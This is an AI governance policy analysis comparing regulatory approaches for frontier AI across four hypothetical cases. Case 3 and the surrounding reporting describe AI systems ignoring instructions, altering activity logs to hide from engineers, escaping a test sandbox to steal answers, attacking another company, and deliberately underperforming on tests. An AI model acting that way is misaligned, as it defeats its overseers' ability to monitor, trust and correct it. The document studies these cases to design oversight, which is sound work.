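On September 29, 2026, the five leading developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, give the staff who run them enough authority, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee read the results. Some of the companies were already doing parts of this, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

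The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration agreed on some. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

These dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, because outsiders should soon be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also appear free to write their own standards, so one with modest standards could pass its audit easily. The audits would reveal more if all six companies had to meet the same standard and publish the results.

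The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, is weaker. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The shared alerts may be its most useful part, since a company that learns of a rival's accident can check its own models for the same fault.

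### Is a pledge to Washington voluntary?

The accord is formally voluntary, and Trump promised on the day it was signed that the government wouldn't restrict AI development. But the companies had seen the Pentagon and the Commerce Department act against Anthropic earlier in the year, and the director of national intelligence now chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines with them. Few executives would be comfortable refusing a government request in those circumstances.

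A company could probably still refuse to sign. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and there is no public evidence that the government has punished them for it. However, neither is among the five leading frontier developers, so their example is weak evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic could have refused.

Government pressure may improve safety by making companies more likely to keep the pledge. But nobody has defined what counts as a breach or how it would be punished, so the government could ignore a friendly company that skipped its audit and retaliate against a careful one that criticized the president. Judge Lin found that officials had already punished Anthropic for its criticism. A law with published penalties would give companies a similar incentive to comply and would be much harder to abuse for political ends.

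### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

Other industries have regulated themselves for much longer. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public came to distrust chemical companies everywhere. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program that required every member to adopt codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning.

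Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members improved their environmental performance no faster than nonmembers, and perhaps more slowly. Companies with worse records were more likely to join. The program had no explicit penalties at the time, so a heavy polluter could improve its reputation by joining without changing much. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later estimated that members' plants released about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the program.

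In a separate 2013 study, the same two researchers estimated that Responsible Care cut the chance of an accident at members' plants by about two-thirds. The program probably did better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. Self-regulation may therefore work better for AI risks that also threaten the developer, such as the theft of its model's weights, than for a customer using the model to attack strangers.

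American nuclear operators went further after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year. About every two years, INPO sends a team of experts, including people who work at other plants, to rate each plant. Chief executives hear one another's ratings at a private meeting. A bad rating is embarrassing, and it is also expensive because the industry's mutual insurer considers ratings when it sets premiums.

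The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged it a success. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end public support for all of them. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also deserves some of the credit for safer reactors, and it's difficult to say how much.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO needed the regulator. INPO had criticized the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing report to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Even together, the two bodies can fail, as they did when both missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten almost all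 the way through the reactor's lid.

### Could AI developers copy INPO?

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Many chemical companies | Every American nuclear plant operator | Different companies for each pledge |
| Inspection | Mostly by the companies themselves | Visiting experts, about every two years | Outside auditors due by December 31 |
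| Cost of a bad result | No explicit penalty | Pressure from other chief executives and higher premiums | Mainly bad publicity |
| Government power behind it | Pollution law, separate from the program's codes | The NRC can shut a plant | The EU can withdraw a model; American powers are improvised |
| Competition between members | Strong | Little | Intense |

Frontier AI has one of INPO's advantages, since a handful of companies can watch each other closely. They also share some of the consequences when one of them has an accident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, every leading developer faced demands for new rules.

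Competition is the biggest difference. When utilities founded INPO, most had a local monopoly, so a plant manager lost nothing by teaching another utility how to avoid an accident. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and guard their methods. An inspector on loan from one could learn a lot about the other's next model. Inspections would probably need permanent staff who don't work for any developer, and companies might have to share findings about failures without revealing how they train their models. Antitrust law could also prevent members from agreeing to delay a release together.

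Inspectors would also have less established knowledge to rely on. Nuclear engineers had decades of experience with reactors and broadly agreed on how to run one, whereas AI researchers still disagree about which safeguards work. An AI institute could start with safeguards that are easier to judge, such as security against theft and controls that stop agents from attacking other companies' systems. Frontier AI also has no mutual insurer that rewards good ratings with lower premiums.

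An AI institute might eventually include Chinese developers. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators founded a worldwide association modeled on INPO, and Soviet operators joined before the Cold War ended. But every operating nuclear plant has an owner that the association can visit. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, people who never joined an institute can run it and remove its safeguards.

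## How would each model handle the same four cases?

The differences between the five governance models are easiest to see when we apply them to the same cases. The four cases here are invented, but each resembles something that happened or nearly happened in 2026. We assume that each model works alone and about as well as its supporters could reasonably expect. Under state control, officials direct the developer's work from inside the company. The dedicated regulator has the powers that the strongest bills in Congress would give it.

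### Case 1: a model that can break into widely used software

*Six weeks before a planned release, a developer's testers find that its new model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in software that most banks and hospitals use.*

The developer learns first under every governance model, because nobody else has the AI model yet, and others may not find out for a long time. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During that time, someone has to decide whether to hold back the release, and someone has to warn the software's makers so they can repair the flaws.

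Under state control, officials inside the company would probably know within days and could order it to wait. They could also pass the flaws to the software makers in secret. The most likely failure is that officials keep some of the flaws for their own spies to use, which leaves hospitals exposed to anyone else who finds them.

A dedicated regulator would learn when the developer submitted its test results, and it could block the release, but it would be short of time. The EU's Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model, according to METR (2026), which would take up at least four of the six weeks. If each of the five leading developers released a major model every two months and each review took 30 days, the regulator would have two or three reviews under way at any moment.

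A regulator that falls behind may not be able to stop a release. OpenAI's June blueprint would make CAISI testing compulsory before a model is released, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block the model, and that the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline.

Sector agencies would know only if the developer chose to tell them. Bank and hospital regulators could then press the institutions they oversee to install fixes quickly, which would help a lot, but they couldn't delay the release.

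Nobody could sue yet, because nobody has been hurt. The test result would still matter, since a jury would be hard on a company that knew about the danger and released the model anyway. But if an attack followed, the victims might never find out which model the attackers had used.

Self-regulation is the fastest option, and it can work. In August, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model, according to Fortune (2026). But a rival may release a similar model a month later.

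The warnings still have to reach the right people, no matter who holds back the release. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a government clearinghouse that would pass developers' reports to groups of defenders who had already planned their response. Mehta notes that neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's export control bureau can currently require such reports.

### Case 2: a chatbot that encourages self-harm

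*A chatbot that millions of people use tells a vulnerable teenager that suicide would be a reasonable choice.*

The developer could learn of this within seconds if its monitoring flagged the conversation. Otherwise, the family would probably find the saved messages later. Either way, there is a record of the conversation, and both the victim and the company are known.

This case suits the courts because the family can sue under existing law and a leading developer can afford to pay. But lawsuits are slow. If one conversation in ten million went wrong in this way and people had 100 million conversations a day (both numbers are invented), ten would go wrong each day, or 7,300 during a two-year lawsuit. The lawsuit would help other users only if the company fixed the chatbot before the verdict.

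Sector agencies also have some relevant powers. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate whether the company misled people about the chatbot's safety, and the FDA can act if the company offered it as a treatment. These agencies are most likely to fail because they move slowly or because a general chatbot falls between their jurisdictions. Congress has shown some interest in closing that gap. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, including harms from chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

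A dedicated regulator for frontier AI might not regard this as its job, since one death falls far below the threshold for a catastrophe in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The EU's Code is broader, and METR's summary lists deadlines of 10 days for reporting a death and 15 days for reporting serious harm to health. A report still depends on the company finding out and accepting that its model was involved.

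State control handles this case badly. National security officials would be watching for cyberattacks and stolen model weights, and a single family's complaint could easily get lost. The family might also find it harder to sue if the government owned the developer.

Self-regulation has a role because only the company can interrupt the conversation while it is happening. But a company earns more from a chatbot that people find hard to stop using, so it may be slow to change the features that keep them talking.

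### Case 3: an internal system that evades instructions

*A developer uses an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its next generation of models. The system begins to ignore some instructions and to alter its activity logs so that engineers won't notice. It hasn't harmed anyone outside the company.*

Even the developer may not know about this for a while. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment, apparently to steal the answers to a hacking test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

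In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Outsiders noticed both incidents because the agents had left OpenAI's systems. In case 3 the system stays inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that internal use produces none of the user complaints, press coverage and independent research that a released product does. Internal systems also often have fewer safeguards and may have permission to change code or start training runs.

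Courts and sector agencies therefore have almost nothing to act on. Fear of a later lawsuit may make the developer somewhat more careful, but only about problems it knows it has.

Under self-regulation, the engineers who discover the problem can switch the system off within the hour, but this slows their own research, and rivals may keep going. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in the article doubted that others would follow, asking, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

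A company can also limit what outsiders see. OpenAI let independent researchers investigate the attack, but Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity. OpenAI had detected something irregular in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked.

State control would put officials on site with the power to stop the system. But if they were running the project to beat China, they would want the research to continue as much as any company would. Secrecy would also keep out the independent researchers who found the German wiki.

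### Do current rules cover internal use?

A dedicated regulator can handle case 3 only if its powers begin before a model's release. California comes closest so far. Large developers there must normally send the state a summary of internal risks every three months, so a developer could use a model internally for six weeks and release it between two summaries. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that the law doesn't define "extensively". The company decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose.

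The state has no independent way to check whether the summaries are accurate. The public can't check them either, because the law, as published on CounselStack, exempts them from public records requests.

California's incident reports might not help. A state official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. In case 3 the deception happens during ordinary work, so the law's exception for tests designed to provoke it doesn't apply. But the developer could still argue that the behavior didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but according to METR, the auditors will check whether a company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

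*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it "an open question" whether Europe's AI Act covers internal use at all. Kwon and Casper think it covers most internal systems, because the act applies to systems a company puts into service for its "own use". Even if it does, the AI Office gets a detailed report on a model only when the model goes on the market. Before that, the office mainly sees a high-level description of the company's safety process.

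Federal proposals have similar gaps. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the government demand code and model weights, but its ban on deployment would apply only once a model left the developer's custody. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan covered decisions about internal use, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that its definition of a safety incident left out models that deceive their developers. The SAFE Act would do more because it provides for tests before a model is used internally.

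OpenAI asked California in August to extend its law to models still in training or testing. The company wants developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but not case 3, where the system has deceived only its own developer.

### What would work in case 3?

The duty to report has to depend on how the system behaves, since waiting for harm defeats the purpose. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest requiring reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or show that a safeguard failed. They also warn that if the duty applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment, the company has a reason to skip the assessment.

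Reports aren't enough when the system may have altered the records behind them. Somebody independent needs access to logs the system can't edit and the power to halt internal use. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have similar access, since they work at reactors and can see monitoring data in real time. The same requirements apply to a company or a state project as well as to a regulator. People who monitor the system may find it hard to switch it off if they report to those who need its results.

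Employees could raise the alarm too, but the law protects some more than others. California protects staff responsible for managing risk if they report a serious danger, and all employees if they report that their employer broke the law. An ordinary engineer who noticed the altered logs might have no protection if the company hadn't broken any law.

Rules also have to account for a system that changes without being released. Mehta suggests a score that multiplies the computing power used in training by how independently the system acts and how much it can reach, with the last two each rated from 0 to 1. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁷ operations is rated 0.8 for independence and 0.05 for reach. Its score is 4 × 10²⁵. If the company connects it to many more internal systems and its reach rises to 0.5, the score rises tenfold and stricter controls begin automatically.

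This is a sensible way to catch gradual change, but only the computing power is easy to measure. The company would supply much of the evidence for the other two numbers and would benefit if they were low. A simpler first step would be to learn what the systems are doing. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

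### Case 4: a foreign open-weight model

*A Chinese company publishes the weights of a model as capable as the one in case 1. Within hours, people around the world have copies.*

Everyone learns of the model on the same day, and no American institution can recall it. The company has no US license to lose and may have no US assets for a court to seize. China's government could have stopped the release beforehand, but *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that even Chinese rules give no power to recall copies held abroad. A stricter domestic law doesn't remove this limit of jurisdiction.

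The US government could still make the model harder to use. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a letter arguing that people will ordinarily reach the largest open models through cloud companies, which can check customers' identities and limit their use. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 advanced chips to run its Kimi K3 model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a recent rental price of $7.19 an hour for one of Nvidia's best chips, so 64 of them would cost about $460 an hour. That would soon be too expensive for a teenager but not for a criminal gang, which would also look for a cloud company in a country that doesn't require identity checks.

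A regulator could impose such checks on American cloud companies, and courts could hold those companies liable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends making commercial distributors of open models responsible for foreseeable harm. According to Axios, the Trump administration considered a similar order last year, which would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such liability would give victims somebody to sue, but it would not affect a person who ran the model on private machines.

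The government could also blacklist the developer, but this would mostly be a punishment. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). By mid-October it had still not blacklisted Chinese open-weight developers (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A ban on using the models would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, run on its own machines, to fight off the July attack (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library*).

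Washington has more influence over the next model than over one already public. Since November 19, a Commerce Department rule has used license requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The Business Times' sources say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. They also say Z.AI's next flagship model is late, partly because American companies have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. But Z.AI released a smaller model in November that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size, so better methods may make up for some of the lost computing power.

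An international agreement could in principle do more. Belfield proposes that countries be allowed to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their rules for frontier AI. For this to work with China, it would have to want the chips enough to accept inspections, and it would have less reason to accept them as its own chips improved.

Delay is valuable if people use it to repair software. Suppose a million computers have the flaws from case 1, and each week owners fix 10% of the computers that are still vulnerable. After two weeks, 810,000 remain vulnerable. After six months, roughly the current lead over the best open-weight model in cyber tasks, about 65,000 do, and after a year about 4,000. Because of case 4, any success in case 1 provides only a head start. Sector agencies, which could do little about the release in case 1, are more useful here because they can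 push banks and hospitals to finish the repairs.

### The results

| Case | Model | Who learns, and when | Who can act, and how | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Hacking ability before release** | State control | Officials, within days | Officials order a delay | They keep the flaws for spying |
| | Dedicated regulator | The regulator, when it gets test results | It refuses approval | Too few testers to keep up |
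| | Sector agencies | Only if the developer tells them | They press banks and hospitals to make repairs | They can't delay the release |
| | Liability | Victims, after an attack | Courts award damages | Nobody can trace the attack |
| | Self-regulation | The developer, at once | It delays the release | A rival doesn't |
| **2. Chatbot and self-harm** | State control | Officials, if a complaint reaches them | Officials order a change | Security work takes priority |
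| | Dedicated regulator | The regulator, within days in the EU if the company reports | Fines or orders, if its remit covers one death | The harm is too small to count |
| | Sector agencies | Agencies, after complaints | Consumer or medical law | Slow work, or a gap between fields |
| | Liability | The family, often after a death | Courts award damages | Years of delay |
| | Self-regulation | The developer, possibly within seconds | It stops the conversation or changes the product | Safer design costs it users |
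| **3. Evasive internal system** | State control | Officials inside, once staff notice | Officials order a shutdown | They want the research to continue |
| | Dedicated regulator | Its inspectors, or the next report | An order to halt internal use, if the law allows it | Its powers begin at release |
| | Sector agencies | Probably nobody | Almost no power before harm | No agency is responsible |
| | Liability | Nobody outside | No claim until somebody is hurt | The warning stays secret |
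| | Self-regulation | Engineers, if the logs are reliable | They switch it off | Competition, or altered logs |
| **4. Foreign open weights** | State control | Everyone, on release | Trade powers and limits on hosting | Copies are already abroad |
| | Dedicated regulator | Everyone, on release | Rules for American cloud companies | Users move to foreign hosts |
| | Sector agencies | Everyone, on release | Pressure to repair software | Repairs take too long |
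| | Liability | Victims, after harm | Suits against distributors | The developer is out of reach |
| | Self-regulation | Everyone, on release | American companies help defenders and protect their own models | The foreign company never agreed to the rules |

### Which models do best where?

Lawsuits and sector agencies both do best in case 2, where the harm is visible and the company is easy to identify. Case 3 is clearly the worst for sector agencies, but lawsuits may do even worse in case 4 than in case 3. The threat of a lawsuit gives an American developer some reason to keep an internal system from escaping, but it gives the foreign developer in case 4 hardly any reason to be careful.

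State control and a dedicated regulator are most useful in case 1, because they can stop a release before anyone gets hurt. They could be just as useful in case 3, but only if they had people inside the company and authority over models it never plans to sell. Self-regulation offers the quickest response in the first three cases. When it fails there, it is usually because the company that knows about the problem loses money or time by fixing it.

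The public record probably makes courts and existing agencies look better than they are. Most of their work leaves a record of complaints, settlements and fines, and nearly all of it concerns products that people can see. If a system like the one in case 3 evaded its instructions for months and then stopped, there might be no record.

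## Can the models be combined or taken in stages?

Governments can use more than one model. Drivers, for example, must obey the speed limit and also pay for crashes they cause by driving carelessly below it. An AI law could similarly combine a regulator with lawsuits or private inspectors. It could also start with light rules and add stronger ones as the danger grows.

### Rules and lawsuits together

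Economists often favor using regulation and liability together. A rule can require precautions against accidents too large for a company to pay for, while liability gives the company a reason to do more than the rule requires, including taking precautions the regulator doesn't know about.

The developer from the earlier examples has $100 billion in assets and won't voluntarily spend $2 billion to halve the chance of a $1 trillion accident. Suppose its engineers also know of a fraud filter that would cost $50 million a year and save the public $200 million. Suppose too that the regulator knows only about the $2 billion precaution, and that fraud victims can sue and win.

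| | Does the developer take the $2 billion precaution? | Does it install the fraud filter? | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | No | Yes | $150 million |
| Rule alone | Yes | No | $3 billion |
| Both | Yes | Yes | $3.15 billion |

Rules can also make lawsuits easier to win. In many states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself, which spares the victim the expense of proving what reasonable care required.

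Regulation and liability conflict when obeying a rule shields a company from a lawsuit. Courts usually treat compliance as evidence of care, not as a complete defense, but Ball notes that many states have created defenses for companies whose products met federal standards. Federal law can have the same effect. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected a patient's state-law claims over a catheter that burst during surgery, because the FDA had approved the device through its most demanding review.

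A complete defense makes sense if the rule already requires every precaution worth its cost. If the rule is only a minimum, the defense removes the reason to exceed it, and the developer in the example wouldn't install the fraud filter. Early AI rules will probably be minimums, because nobody yet knows what a full set of precautions would include.

Lawsuits can also make a regulator's job harder, because a company that expects to be sued may avoid writing down what it knows about a risk. Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation by barring National Transportation Safety Board accident reports from use in damages suits. An AI law could keep incident reports out of court in the same way, while leaving victims free to prove the facts by other means.

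### Regulatory markets

In a regulatory market, the government decides what safety rules must achieve, and competing private regulators work out how to achieve it. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, outlined the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They describe how it could reduce the risk that people use frontier models to make biological weapons:

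1. The government announces when it will start licensing private regulators, and a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one.
2. It sets the outcome. The private regulator's tests must give "high confidence" that a model won't help terrorists produce dangerous toxins.
3. A group of experts decides which applicants have good enough methods to get a license.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed regulator and pays it a fee. The private regulator designs the tests, and the government can authorize it to impose requirements and fines.
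5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the license of a private regulator that falls short.

The main attraction is that the fees would draw money and talent into testing. Engineers who wouldn't take a government salary might join a well-funded startup.

Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient private regulator. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that these regulators would compete on cost but not on safety, because they would all have to meet the outcome the government sets. A lenient regulator might attract clients for a while, but it would lose them all if it lost its license, and its rivals would have a reason to report it. Hadfield thinks private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured by industry than a public one.

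This reply assumes that the government can tell when a private regulator is failing. Officials can do this fairly easily for self-driving cars by counting crashes, but it is much harder for biological weapons. If each of the five leading developers had a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe, the average wait for the first one would be about 20 years. A clean record would therefore be very weak evidence that the tests worked. Officials would have to test the approved models themselves by attacking them, which takes much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply.

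Frontier AI may also have too few developers to sustain competition between private regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept that this competition would be difficult if only two or three companies built a particular kind of AI. Even with five companies, there would be room for only two regulators if each needed at least two clients to avoid depending on one, and revoking one regulator's license would leave the other with a monopoly. Hadfield and Clark suggest that several countries could license the same regulators to enlarge the market.

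Credit rating agencies show what can go wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities, and many of the top-rated securities later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark point out that the agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes.

The government could also pay private regulators directly, but the results depend on what it pays them for. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model in which private regulators decide whether to invest in good tests, and companies see that decision before choosing how careful to be. Without government incentives, the regulators chose cheap tests that caught nobody. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company they caught didn't solve the problem, because good tests led companies to behave safely, which left nobody to catch. Paying regulators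 every time worked better, as long as they lost the payment when they missed unsafe behavior they should have found.

Suppose good tests cost $4 million per company and the government's payment is $10 million. A regulator whose tests make a company behave safely loses $4 million under the bounty scheme, because it receives no payment, but makes $6 million under the alternative. This result is only theoretical, and the alternative still requires the government to find out what private regulators have missed.

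### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball would make private oversight voluntary and reward developers for accepting it. A legislature would create a commission to license private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose a body, meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, victims couldn't sue the developer when somebody else misused its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

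The protection wouldn't cover harm that a developer's own systems cause. Victims of the Hugging Face breach could therefore still sue OpenAI. Claims under consumer protection and civil rights laws would also continue.

Ball compares developers to phone companies, which don't have to compensate people when a caller commits fraud. He also argues that almost any misuse of something as general as intelligence is foreseeable, so courts could blame developers for nearly all of it. But an AI model can often recognize a dangerous request and refuse it, which a phone network can't do with a fraudulent call. Legal protection would weaken the developer's reason to improve those refusals. In the earlier example, the developer would install the fraud filter only if its certifier required it.

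Ball suggests a weaker version that would protect developers only when the damage was below a limit, such as $500 million. A developer with $100 billion in assets would still have to pay for misuse that did between $500 million and $100 billion of damage, so it would keep much of its incentive to prevent serious misuse.

Ball doesn't say who would pay the private bodies, though it would probably be the developers. To discourage leniency, he proposes that if the commission revoked a body's license, every developer that body had certified would lose its legal protection. A careful developer would therefore want to avoid a certifier that was popular with careless developers.

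This punishment might be too harsh to use. If three of the five leading developers shared a certifier, closing it would expose all three to lawsuits at once, so officials might prefer to overlook its failings. Legislators would also have to decide whether developers lost their protection for harm already done. If developers kept it, the people whose injuries had exposed the lax certifier might be unable to sue.

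### Independent verification organizations

The independent verification organizations in MONITOR and FRONTIER are more like ordinary inspectors, because the government would keep the power to block a model. Winter and Bullock support the basic idea but note that the government still needs a competent office to license and supervise the private bodies.

The developer pays the verifier and also chooses it, so the main protection against leniency is the threat of losing the license. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that a different payment system would work better. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from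 a central fund and knew that somebody might recheck their readings. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

An AI regulator could charge developers a levy and assign verifiers by lottery. The lottery would achieve less if only two or three organizations were good enough to take part. Each new verifier would also need time to learn the developer's systems, and rechecking its work would be harder than measuring smoke a second time.

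| | Regulatory markets | Ball's proposal | Verification organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do developers have to take part? | Yes | No | Yes, for the largest under FRONTIER |
| Who sets the standard? | Government sets the outcome, and private regulators design the tests | Private bodies | Government |
| Who pays? | Developers | Not specified | Developers |
| What discourages leniency? | Loss of the license | Loss of the license and of every client's legal protection | Loss of the license |
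| Main weakness | Few developers, and outcomes that are hard to observe | Less reason to prevent misuse | Developers choose their own inspectors |

### Preparing before regulating

In April 2026, Winter and Bullock proposed a strategy called "radical optionality", in which governments would avoid heavy rules for now but spend a lot on being able to regulate well later. Nobody knows which rules very powerful AI will need, but governments will need information and experts in almost any scenario.

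Winter and Bullock want the government to protect whistleblowers, expand CAISI, set voluntary security standards for AI labs and require developers to report on their models. They also want it to hire more experts than today's rules require, and perhaps to create a reserve corps of industry specialists it could call on in an emergency. Most of this would cost companies very little. By their estimate, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

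The strategy is "radical" because of how much its proponents would spend. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is still worth paying for if it might improve the outcome of such an important change. Whether it is worth paying for depends on how large the danger is. Suppose a program costs $500 million a year and has a 5% chance of halving that year's risk of a $1 trillion accident. The program is worth $250 million, half its cost, if the risk is 1%, and $1.25 billion if the risk is 5%.

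One objection to radical optionality is that a government with the means to regulate will find reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock reply that powers to collect information and test models are hard to abuse, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies that hold them. They deliberately left broader emergency powers out of their proposal, and cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of how governments can misuse them. Bullock (2026) adds that radical optionality is compatible with private regulators and with Weil's plan for stricter liability, so adopting it now wouldn't prevent a government from choosing either later.

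Hadfield also proposes a light first step, a national registry of frontier models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how large each model was, what data they had used, how they had tested it and what risks they knew about. A model wouldn't have to pass a test to be registered, but business customers would have to check that it was registered, so officials could quickly stop most commercial use by suspending its registration.

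The registry would also cover foreign developers that sell to American businesses, though it wouldn't stop a criminal from running a downloaded model. The law would need to limit the grounds for suspension, or the registry could easily become a licensing system.

### Stronger powers when a trigger is reached

Winter and Bullock say only in general terms when preparation should give way to heavier regulation, but they suggest conditional rules, which take effect when a specified event occurs. For example, a law could let developers release models after filing a report, but require independent tests once any model could break into well-defended networks. After a serious incident, it could require approval for every release. Congress would have to spell out the stronger powers in the law from the start.

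Mehta bases a similar system on banking rules. Since the 2008 crisis, banks have had to hold more capital against riskier assets, and regulators can raise the requirement during a lending boom. Mehta would likewise tighten controls on developers' internal systems when capabilities improved unusually fast. Companies might have to isolate a model from their networks, restrict its tools, deploy it more slowly or pay for more audits. The controls would tighten at once if a model passed a dangerous-capability threshold.

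One of Mehta's measures counts the hours experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those with better access. In an illustrative version, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour of using it from outside. A company could therefore raise its score fivefold by giving the same testers full access, so it would have a reason to be more open.

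Triggers need reliable measurements, which are scarce. Anthropic found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and models can deliberately do badly on tests. A law could treat an unclear result as a crossed threshold, so that the developer would have to show that stronger controls weren't needed. Incidents are easier to recognize but are useful triggers only if small accidents come before a catastrophe.

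### Reforming institutions and building resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want much more attention to the society that AI enters. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

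They would adapt institutions to AI rather than leave them as they are or assume that AI will displace them. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years. They would therefore ask how to make drug testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it on computers.

They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely mainly on controlling who has them or making them safe. They call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defense. Repairing software and screening DNA orders are good examples, since both help no matter who built the model.

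Resilience also matters where AI is part of an essential service. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone is managing the risks. A hospital that depends on one model needs a way to keep working if the model fails or the government takes it offline, as it did with Fable 5.

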